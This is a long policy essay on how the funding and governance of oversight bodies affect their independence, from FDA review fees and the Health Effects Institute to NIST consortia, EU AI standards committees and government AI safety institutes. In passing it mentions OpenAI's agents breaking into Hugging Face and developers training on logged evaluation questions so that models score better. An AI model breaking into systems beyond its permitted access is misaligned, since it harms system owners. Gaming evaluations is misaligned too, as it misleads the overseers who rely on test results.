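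The FDA published the proposed commitment letter on 14 August 2026. It covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032 and includes a discretionary one-time extension of a review deadline, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If reviewers can use the extension when late evidence raises doubts, it could relieve some of the pressure that worried Carpenter and his colleagues. The letter also provides for new meetings about manufacturing problems, which often delay approvals even when the clinical results are good. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls the deal the first in thirty years to be shorter, cheaper and "lighter on hiring".

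The government has also used the talks for its own purposes. It wanted companies to run more of their first human trials in the United States, and it proposed a $10 million penalty for running them abroad. By April the industry had apparently persuaded the FDA to replace the penalty with a $2 million fee reduction for companies that ran these trials in the United States, though the deal was not yet final, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). Neither version would have made reviews more accurate. When Congress must renew a fee law, both governments and companies can easily use the renewal to pursue other goals.

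The public comment period closed on 16 October. The FDA must now consider the comments, make any changes and send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, as Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* explains. Congress then has until the end of September 2027 to pass a new law. The president signed the last renewal on 30 September 2022, the day the old authority ran out.

If Congress misses the deadline, the FDA will lose its power to collect the fees. As past deadlines approached, officials prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers, according to BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group. Fees now cover 77% of the program's spending. If they cover about the same share of its staff, they fund roughly 4,000 full-time posts.

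The FDA could use its fee reserves to delay layoffs. The law requires it to build up at least ten weeks of reserves, and to reduce its fees if it holds more than 14. At the end of fiscal year 2025 it had $335 million available, enough for about 11.5 weeks. But federal agencies must normally give 60 days' notice of layoffs, so managers would have to send the notices while much of that money was still unspent. Some reviewers might leave before receiving a notice.

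Companies would suffer too, because they cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, and their applications would sit in a longer queue. The industry is therefore unlikely to try to end the fees to punish the FDA for a strict decision, and the Chamber is urging Congress to renew them well before the deadline. The same expiry date would be much more dangerous for an overseer whose payers would prefer not to face any review. An AI developer that can release a model without an evaluation may be quite content to let the evaluator's funding lapse.

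## Bodies funded jointly by government and industry, or by a company through a trust

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit, studies how air pollution affects health. Since 1980 it has taken money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the companies that make cars and engines. HEI aims for equal shares from government and industry, so its record is a long test of a one-for-one co-funding rule. By contrast, the law on drug review fees sets a minimum for public funding but lets the industry's share keep growing.

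### How HEI keeps its funders away from the results

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), described the result as "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. Greenbaum recalled that the EPA's head and the industry's chief executives set up HEI because they wanted research both sides could trust. The companies would have had to pay for testing anyway, which probably made them more willing to share control of it.

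According to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, half of HEI's core funds came from the agency and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. The funders renew their support every five years, on the basis of a research plan they have helped to shape. Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) sets out what happens next:

1. Funders, scientists and other groups suggest topics, and HEI's research committee settles the priorities.
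2. HEI invites applications. Outside experts score them, and the research committee recommends the best to HEI's board for approval.
3. The research committee supervises the studies. Outside auditors check a study partway through if it involves human subjects or is likely to affect regulation.
4. A separate review committee examines the final report and writes a critique of it.
5. HEI publishes the report with the critique, whether or not the funders will like the findings.

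The EPA and the companies must both accept the members of HEI's board, but the board appoints the two committees without consulting the funders. Nobody on the board or the committees may be affiliated with a funder. The funders can therefore influence the agenda and refuse to renew their support, but they cannot pick the researchers or hold back a report. HEI also takes no policy positions, because its board feared that people would see later studies as attempts to defend those positions.

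Joint approval of the board works because the two funders want different things. Vehicle makers would reject a board that leaned towards regulation, and the EPA would reject one that leaned towards the industry. Equal funding would protect an AI evaluator much less if the government mainly wanted domestic developers to succeed.

### The reanalysis of the Six Cities study

HEI's hardest case began with two studies of air pollution and death rates. In 1993 a Harvard team that had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. Two years later, a study of about 550,000 people enrolled by the American Cancer Society found that death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on both studies when it set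 limits on fine particles in 1997.

Industry groups and some lawmakers attacked the studies and demanded the data, which the Harvard team would not release because it had promised participants confidentiality. The EPA, the industry and Congress called for a reanalysis, and HEI arranged for an outside team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to see all the data.

Krewski's team first compared samples of the data with original records, such as questionnaires and death certificates, and recalculated the published results. It found some errors, including a programming mistake that had cut short the follow-up of some participants, but its own estimates were 28% and 18%. It then tried other statistical models and added factors the original researchers had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, though it was stronger among people with less education. In the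 Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and allowing for it weakened the link with particles. In its 2025 annual report, the Health Effects Institute says the reanalysis, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings.

Vehicle makers were paying about half of HEI's core costs, and the result supported limits that they had reason to oppose. This is better evidence of independence than any description of committees. But the limits did not threaten vehicle makers alone, because power stations and factories also produce fine particles. The Harvard team and the EPA would also have closely examined a hostile report, so biasing it towards industry would have been unusually risky, as most of HEI's studies attract far less attention.

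The reanalysis did not end the dispute. In 2013 Republicans on the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the same data.

Other HEI reports have also gone against its funders' interests. A study it published in 2025 found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably helped reduce harm to newborns. HEI has a separate energy program, and HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ConocoPhillips, Halliburton, ExxonMobil and the EPA among its funders. One of the program's studies found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around the sites it examined. Another, more welcome to the industry, suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from buildings helps limit exposure.

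Outside assessments of HEI are harder to find than its own. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, found HEI's research to be of high quality and saw no reason to stop funding it. It also reported that EPA and industry officials considered the work credible, but those officials represented HEI's two funders. Its main criticism concerned relevance. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy questions, and the auditors thought more open dialogue between the agency and HEI would raise the number of relevant projects. They may well be right, but such dialogue would also give a funder more say over what HEI studies.

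### When the industry chooses the questions

American cigarette makers showed how much a funder can gain from controlling the research agenda. After studies linked smoking to lung cancer, they set up a research committee in 1954 and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later. Its formal structure looked respectable, because a board of outside scientists awarded the grants and most of the researchers could publish what they found.

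The tobacco companies supplied all the money, however, and much of it went to research on the general biology of disease instead of the effects of cigarettes. The companies' lawyers also selected "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board, some of which were intended to help in court. Good research on other causes of cancer helped the companies argue that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused the disease. The council closed under the companies' 1998 settlement with the states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had used the council in a decades-long fraud on the public.

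A rule against suppressing results would have achieved little here, because the council often never commissioned the studies that would have been most damaging. A public co-funder with a say in the agenda could have asked for them. Similarly, an AI evaluator could publish every result and still mislead people if developers steered it towards tests their models were likely to pass.

The best measurements of how sponsorship relates to results come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

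| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

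Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did slightly better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A company can run a careful trial and still favour its product by comparing it with a weak rival or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The difference could also arise without bias, because companies may pay for large trials only when a product already looks promising. The review cannot show how much of the difference comes from bias.

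Selective reporting can mislead regulators too. *Credibility of Scientists* (Sass, 2006), a letter from a scientist at an environmental advocacy group, described how EPA staff compared studies on whether the weedkiller atrazine causes genetic mutations. All the studies that companies had submitted to the agency found that it did not, and the staff reported a selection bias.

These comparisons mostly involve studies that a company ran or commissioned on its own product, so they do not show how much bias to expect at HEI, where funders cannot choose the researchers or block the reports. They still suggest that reviewing a finished study is a poor substitute for controlling who designs it.

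### A co-funder that pays less

HEI's funding may no longer be split equally between government and industry, because public funding has shrunk. The table uses the accounts in HEI's annual report and a federal award record republished by HigherGov. It counts all of HEI's general industry contributions as core funding, though some may come from outside the vehicle industry.

| Period | EPA core grants | Industry contributions | EPA share of the two |
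|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2024 | $4.30m | $5.27m | 45% |
| Year to June 2025 | $2.22m | $5.25m | 30% |
| 2025 to 2030, yearly average | $3.00m | $5.25m, if unchanged | 36% |

The figure for the year to June 2025 may be low partly because a five-year funding round was ending. But the new award is also smaller. The EPA granted HEI $15 million for the five years from September 2025, which is 40% less, before adjusting for inflation, than the $25 million for 2015 to 2020 recorded in EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

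A strict one-for-one rule would now require HEI to refuse some industry money. It gets $3 million a year from the EPA, so it could accept only $3 million from industry, and its core budget would fall to $6 million from about $9.6 million in the year to June 2024. If it keeps all the industry money instead, companies will provide nearly two-thirds of its core funding. HEI would struggle to absorb a cut because it spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025 and ended that year with net assets of $5.9 million.

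The EPA still provided 56% of HEI's total revenue, because its contracts for energy research more than doubled to $5.1 million. HEI as a whole would therefore have met a rule requiring at least half of a body's income to be public, even though public money made up well under half of the income for its core air-pollution program.

No single vehicle maker could do comparable damage to HEI by leaving. HEI lists 19 vehicle and engine companies as sponsors of its core research. Even if they gave all the industry money, each would contribute an average of about $276,000, or 2% of HEI's revenue.

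The source of the public money has also changed. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806* (2026) lists all of HEI's federal grant spending for the year to June 2025 under the EPA's research office. The agency has since been breaking up that office. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports that some industry allies welcomed the move. The new grant comes from the office that regulates air pollution, and the award record lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among its funding goals. HEI's committees still choose the studies, but its public funder may no longer do much to offset the car industry's influence, and either way it has its own interest in what the studies find.

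One alternative is to make the industry's contribution compulsory. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* suggests, as a partial solution, independent research funds that companies would have to pay into. But such a levy would not make a government keep up its own share.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A company acting alone can also give up some control over its money by paying in advance. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to a trust for its Oversight Board, and in 2022 the board announced another $150 million. Meta cannot take these contributions back, and the trust may use them only to fund and run the board.

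The trust also prevents Meta from dismissing board members over unwelcome rulings. Kalkar and colleagues explain that a company owned by the trust holds the members' contracts, and that trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end one. However, Meta did appoint the first trustees.

Meta still decides whether to give its Oversight Board more money. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding the board after that. Staff expected layoffs. The board was judging Meta's decisions while negotiating with Meta over its survival.

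In May the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced new money to keep it running through 2028 but gave no amount (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the sum at $13 million, citing Reuters. Even if that were for a single year, it would be less than half the minimum Meta promised in 2024, though the trust may still hold earlier contributions.

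None of this proves that Meta was punishing the board. The company was cutting costs to pay for AI computing and shifting moderation from people to automated systems. The board had recently criticised Meta's approach to moderation and fact-checking and still received more money. MediaPost also reports that Meta carried out about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the board made from 2020 to 2025. That could mean the board has real influence, or that it tends to recommend things Meta is willing to do.

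The trust cannot guarantee that the board will have work either. Platformer's sources said Meta had been sending the board fewer cases and policy questions in recent months.

A fixed end date also weakens the protection as the money runs down. Just after a large payment, the board can criticise Meta without worrying about the next budget, but a year before the money runs out it has much more to lose. Meta could reduce this problem by topping up the trust every year so that it always held five years' spending. At $30 million a year, the trust would hold $150 million, and the board could keep running for five years after Meta stopped paying. Board members serve three-year terms, so many of those who had angered the company would have left by then. A fund that never needed renewing would cost about $750 million, if it earned 4% a year after inflation.

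## NIST consortia and AI standards committees

Companies can support an oversight body without giving it much cash. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs research groups to which companies contribute staff, data and equipment. Committees that write international technical standards depend on experts whose employers pay for their time. Both help decide what counts as an adequate test of an AI system, and a developer that shaped the test would have less need to pressure the evaluators who use it.

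NIST develops measurement methods and helps turn them into standards. It is not a regulator, as the think tank IFP points out, so its methods matter only when legislators, companies or standards bodies adopt them.

### What members sign

An organisation joins a NIST consortium by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which sets out what it and NIST will each contribute. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* for a food-testing consortium announced in May 2026 has these main terms:

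- A member may give NIST money, materials, equipment or staff time. NIST may not give the member money.
- Every member has at least one seat on a steering committee that helps plan the research, but NIST's consortium manager has the final say on all decisions.
- NIST intends to publish all the members' results together, under codes that hide which member produced which. Members get at least 30 days to check the draft for confidential information.
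- Either side can end the agreement, with or without a reason, on 30 days' notice.

These terms give a company much less power than an ordinary consulting contract would. It can stop contributing, but it cannot replace NIST or veto a paper it dislikes.

Another clause gives members more control over publication. If NIST uses a member's contribution to generate data that would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had the member produced it, NIST needs the member's written permission to release the data during the next five years. This probably matters little for food samples, but if an AI consortium used the same clause, a developer that contributed a model might be able to keep some findings about it private until long after the model was obsolete. The codes would also be less suitable for AI. They let food laboratories compare their accuracy without embarrassment,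 but readers of an AI evaluation need to know which model failed.

### Fees and payment in kind

Many NIST consortia charge an annual fee or accept in-kind support of equal value. The table uses NIST's notices to compare the AI consortium (NIST, 2026) with the Flow Cytometry Standards Consortium (NIST, 2020) and the consortia on construction (NIST, 2023) and genome editing (NIST, 2024).

| Consortium | What a member contributes |
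|---|---|
| Flow cytometry (measuring cells with lasers) | At least $25,000 a year, or the equivalent in kind |
| Additive construction (3D-printed buildings) | At least $10,000 a year, or the equivalent in kind |
| Genome editing | $25,000 a year since January 2026, or the equivalent in kind |
| AI | Expertise, products, data or models, with no sum given in the notice's summary |

Prospective members have sometimes helped set a consortium's fees. According to NIST, organisations interested in joining a consortium called CREME discussed the proposed fees at a public meeting in November 2011 and agreed on changes. The new terms charged founding members $25,000 a year and later members more. Members could also pay with an in-kind contribution if they and NIST agreed on its value, whereas in the flow cytometry consortium NIST alone decides what a contribution is worth.

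The fees are too small to give any one company much financial power. If all 190 organisations on the AI consortium's current list paid $25,000 a year, each would supply about 0.5% of the $4.75 million total, so even a strict per-payer cap would have no effect. Congress allowed NIST's AI testing centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so the combined fees would equal nearly half that amount.

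In-kind contributions can be far less equal. A developer that lends an engineer who costs $500,000 a year contributes work worth the $25,000 minimum in under three weeks. If the engineer stays all year, the developer contributes 20 times the minimum, along with knowledge that NIST may be unable to buy elsewhere. Unless someone puts a value on such help, nobody can calculate what share of the AI consortium's resources comes from developers or check that share against a funding cap.

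Companies also benefit from membership. NIST offers members of the genome-editing consortium a seat on the steering committee and access to tools before their public release. A developer with early access to a new AI test could prepare its model for the test, but could also help find mistakes in it.

### The AI consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and the consortium began work in January 2024 with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to include innovation, AI adoption and the promotion of American AI technology. In July, NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

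NIST planned six task groups. One is to draft standards for testing AI systems, another to write templates for documenting models and data, a third to develop tools for assessing AI's risks and effects, and a fourth to find gaps in the science of evaluation. A fifth, run with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, is to study problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive data from language models. The sixth is to restart the original consortium's work on chemical and biological security.

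NIST's member list, updated on 20 October 2026, has 190 entries, about a third fewer than the original membership. NIST gives no reason for the drop. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement, and some may have declined or not finished the paperwork.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, are all members. They make up less than 4% of the list, but the industry's presence is larger than that because the Frontier Model Forum and several software trade associations are also members. Other members include the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, universities, banks, arms manufacturers and campaigning groups such as the National Fair Housing Alliance.

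The government has set the agenda. NIST chose the six subjects before inviting new members, and it attributes the wider scope to a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI and to the White House's AI Action Plan. The Health Effects Institute's public and private funders wanted different things, but a mandate to promote American AI suits both the government and the developers.

Consortium members help draft standards, which several bodies may approve. The testing group will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then submits to private standards bodies, where other experts can change them. NIST's genome-editing consortium has already worked this way. In CRISPR Medicine News' *Harmonising the Community of Genome Editing*, NIST's Samantha Maragh explains that the consortium's list of terms became the first draft of an international standard, which experts from other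 countries then modified. People who write the first draft are well placed to influence the standard, because later participants usually argue about the text in front of them and may never notice a missing test.

How much companies have influenced the AI consortium's outputs is an open question. Answering it would require comparing the changes each member proposed with the text NIST adopted, which the publicity rules could make harder. The amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a fixed paragraph, and NIST also asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. This limit stops companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement, but it could also discourage a campaigning group from revealing that developers had weakened a draft. That would lower q, the chance of exposure in the earlier inequality.

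### A foundation for private gifts

Some supporters of NIST want it to have a charity that can raise private money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* proposes one modelled on the CDC Foundation, which Congress authorised in 1992 to raise money from individuals, charities and companies for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One argument for such a charity is that NIST is short of money. Congress cut its base budget by 8% to $1.16 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics.

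The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, a bill from two Democrats and two Republicans, would create a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology (the science of measurement). It could accept gifts from companies, pass money to NIST, and pay for fellowships for guest researchers there. The main limits on donors are these:

- The foundation's bylaws must put "appropriate limits" on donors' ability to decide how it uses a gift or who receives it.
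- An annual report must name every donor and any restrictions attached to the gift.
- Officers, staff and board members may not take part in discussions that would affect their own financial interests.
- The foundation's activities may not compromise a government agency's integrity, or appear to.

The bill does not cap how much a single payer can give the foundation or what share of its funding can come from industry. It would let NIST give the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, but it requires a plan for the foundation to become financially self-sustaining within five years. If the foundation raised $10 million a year from companies and received the maximum from NIST, public money would make up 11% of its income.

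Control of the board would also move away from the government. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, would appoint the first 11 voting members, if possible from a list prepared with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. After that, the board would fill its own vacancies. Its members would have to come from several sectors, including private companies and investors, and nobody from the Commerce Department could vote. These rules would do more to protect the foundation from political control than to shield NIST from donors' influence.

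The phrase "appropriate limits" leaves the most important decision to the board. A strict board could put all the gifts into a common fund and choose the projects itself. A lenient one could let a developer pay for research on risks that its models handle well, much as the tobacco companies paid for research on other causes of cancer. IFP supports the foundation but has urged Congress to ensure effective safeguards against donors' conflicts of interest. A numerical cap would be simple to add, but it would need to cover gifts in kind, since computing credits may be easiest for developers to give.

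The foundation does not yet exist. The House science committee approved a version of the bill in 2024, but it did not become law. AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* lists only one action for the new House version, its introduction on 1 April 2025. Roll Call's description of the AI measures that the committee advanced in June 2026 does not include the foundation.

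### Who pays for formal standards

The zero drafts go to bodies that have little money of their own for drafting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Both collect annual dues from their national member organisations and sell copies of their standards. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC collect dues from national members and receive grants from the European Union.

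That money mostly pays for offices, meetings and editing. Experts nominated by the national bodies do the technical work, normally without pay from the standards bodies. A company that sends an employee to a committee is giving in-kind support, as it would by lending an engineer to NIST. By contrast, the levy on American listed companies lets the Financial Accounting Standards Board pay its own people to write accounting rules.

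CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) is writing standards for the EU's AI Act, mainly for uses that the law treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The process runs as follows:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular legal requirements.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write and revise the drafts.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more.
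4. The Commission decides whether to list the finished standard in the EU's official journal. A company that follows a listed standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

A company's employees cannot approve a standard alone, because the national bodies vote on it and the Commission makes the final check. But the national bodies rely on their own committees, which may include the same companies, and few officials can judge every technical choice in a long draft. For example, a requirement to test "representative" cases could be demanding or nearly meaningless, depending on a definition several pages later.

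The experts' time is probably worth far more than their employers' membership fees. Suppose a committee has 100 experts, 55 of them from companies. Each company expert spends 300 hours a year on the drafts, and each of the others spends 60. The companies then supply 55% of the experts but 86% of the hours. At €100 an hour, their experts' time is worth €1.65 million a year, none of which appears in the standards body's accounts.

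The schedule can widen the gap. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the AI standards. Faster work helps companies that need to know the rules, but unpaid participants with other jobs have a harder time keeping up. Attending in person also takes time. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is for outside groups, announced a four-day JTC 21 plenary in Copenhagen.

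### What the headcounts show

In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC 21's participants. Of the 143 people it identified, 55% worked for companies or consultancies (Kroet 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*), while 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society (*Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*). The group's *Bias baked in* (2025) concludes that companies are writing the rules for their own products.

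The numbers are evidence that companies have much better access than civil society, but not that companies got the wording they wanted. Companies also have different interests. A bank that buys AI systems may want demanding tests so that it can trust its suppliers, and a consultancy that sells compliance advice may gain from complicated rules. But a headcount could understate the influence of large developers if their experts spend more hours on the drafts than other participants do.

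The campaigners complained to the Commission that there was no public list of participants, so they had to work from a sample. They also objected to the lack of published minutes and to extensive confidentiality rules. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission defended the system, calling transparency a key principle for standards bodies. It pointed to a mandatory code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC, which participants hear about at the start of every meeting. The code may improve behaviour at meetings, but it does not let outsiders check who attended.

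The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission replied in February 2026 and provided documents, including some from the standards bodies. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, the Ombudsman wrote that this material had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and how its officials take part in JTC 21.

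Industry groups see their large role as a strength. Their *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* calls industry "the main stakeholder contributing to the development of European standards". A committee without people who build AI systems could easily require a test that does not work. That is a good reason to include developers on committees, but they do not need to supply most of the labour.

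### Paid places and balance rules

EU law already allows public money to support organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. They can take part in the discussions but do not have the votes that national standards bodies have. Paying for more of their time would address the imbalance directly. In the example above, raising the other 45 experts from 60 hours a year to 300 would cost €1.08 million a year and reduce the companies' share of the hours from 86% to 55%.

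Universities can also pay for access. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, explain that any employee of Lund University can join Sweden's AI standards work because AI Lund, a network at the university, supports a membership. They still find the opportunity costs that keep civil society away difficult to overcome, and argue that academics should take part much more. Free membership does little for researchers whose employers give them no credit for the months they spend on a draft.

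Balance rules limit each interest's share of committee seats, just as an industry-share cap limits industry's share of the funding. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards developers, has traditionally looked for committees in which no single interest holds a majority of the seats, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. On the Observatory's figures, JTC 21 would fail both tests if all companies counted as one interest. But such rules usually separate producers from users, so a committee could pass with a large corporate majority split between companies that sell AI and companies that buy it, even though many large developers do both. A rule for AI would have to classify participants by who pays them, including consultants whose clients are developers, and it would still not equalise the hours that participants put in.

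The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by Karen Yeung and a co-author named Shaw to move the most disputed standards out of the committees. The Commission would preside over these standards and issue them as "common specifications". The industry groups object that this would create a parallel system and undermine a successful partnership. The Commission would at least be publicly responsible for the text, and it could pay the people who draft it. It would need to hire enough of them, though, because a small team of officials might ask the developers for a first draft.

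## Government AI safety institutes

A government can hire its own experts instead of relying on ones lent by developers. Britain and the United States have public institutes that test frontier models, and the European Union has an AI Office that enforces its AI law. Taxpayers fund all three, so none of them depends on developers' fees. But the British and American institutes can see unreleased models only if developers let them, and all three bodies answer to politicians who also want AI companies to invest and grow.

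### Budgets and legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of a government department and has recruited more than 100 technical staff. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. That puts AISI's yearly budget at roughly $80 million, or £60 million. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI without stating a period. The money would raise AISI's yearly budget by about two-thirds if spread over three years, or by a fifth if spread over ten.

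The American centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, which also runs the AI consortium. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, the centre's whole budget would pay for 40 people. The agent leaderboard run with eight repeats, at about $320,000, would use 3% of that budget.

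The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and is not a separate legal entity. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, but only some of them oversee frontier models because the office also promotes AI in Europe.

The EU's AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can require access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

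AISI and CAISSI have no such powers. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the government in September. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether ministers were considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
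|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | A government department | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The European Commission |
| Yearly budget | About £60m, before the new £120m | $10m | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Money for about 40 at $250,000 each | More than 140 planned in 2024 |
| Can compel access to a model | No | No | Yes |
| Basis for cooperation | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal duties and a voluntary code |

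Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties. *Best Practice*, a guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the code requires developers' model evaluations to be reproducible. That should make the results easier to recheck.

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so AISI may see a new model by invitation weeks before the AI Office can insist on seeing it. Even with legal powers, the office needs enough money and expertise to use what it obtains. A private donor has already paid for tests of AI manipulation on the office's behalf.

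### What developers still control

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI (then the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) asked for a "helpful only" version of each model, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, as well as the version meant for the public. With only the public version, testers may learn how often a model refuses to help with a weapon but not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. AISI also wanted to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune models (train them further on particular tasks).

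AISI also needs time to test a model. Its quickest checks, which a computer runs and grades, took one to two weeks, including quality control and the report. Standard tests with some manual work could also take up to two weeks, and the deepest investigations took several weeks. A worrying result in the quick checks is supposed to trigger the slower ones, but if the developer plans to release the model in ten days, that result may come too late for anyone to follow up.

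To save time, AISI prepares its tests and drafts its reports before it receives a model. It has also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one. The developer would then decide which version to hand over, and AISI acknowledged that nobody had settled what counts as "sufficiently similar".

The developer also knows far more about the model than the testers do. AISI wanted regular talks with the company's technical staff and the results of internal evaluations, to check whether its own tests were showing the model's full abilities. It also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and the test would then make that model look better than it was.

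These terms may have improved since, and AISI now offers recruits "priority access to top models", according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. But developers can withdraw that priority, and an institute without access to the newest models loses most of its purpose.

Voluntary access works better than one might expect because developers get something in return. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in March that AISI had found many vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. A company has good reason to accept free help from a skilled team, but it would have less reason to welcome learning of a problem it could not fix before launch.

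AISI's access to models also depends on the US government, because most of the leading developers are American and Washington can block exports. A larger British budget for AISI would not change this. In a House of Lords debate in June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute said it had been known for a while that "access to US big tech models might be restricted".

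### What the public gets to see

Google DeepMind gave AISI access to its Gemini 3 model before release. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI equivalent access to their latest models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. AISI aims to publish results where it can.

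Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a biological attack could itself be dangerous. But a voluntary system relies heavily on embarrassment, and refusing to name the developers that grant access weakens it. A company that turns testers away faces almost no consequences if nobody knows. The government could publish which developers gave access, what kind of model version they supplied and how many days they allowed, without revealing how to misuse a model.

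Selective publication is another problem. If an institute tests ten models and publishes six reports, readers cannot tell whether the other four results were unremarkable, dangerous or embarrassing to someone. A fixed rule on what to publish and when would help, as long as the institute publicly disclosed the existence of any report it withheld for security reasons.

Readers also need to know how much a test cost. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An AI agent that fails to break into a computer system with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one. A finance ministry that underfunds the tests can therefore make models look safer, even if it doesn't mean to.

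### The Alignment Project

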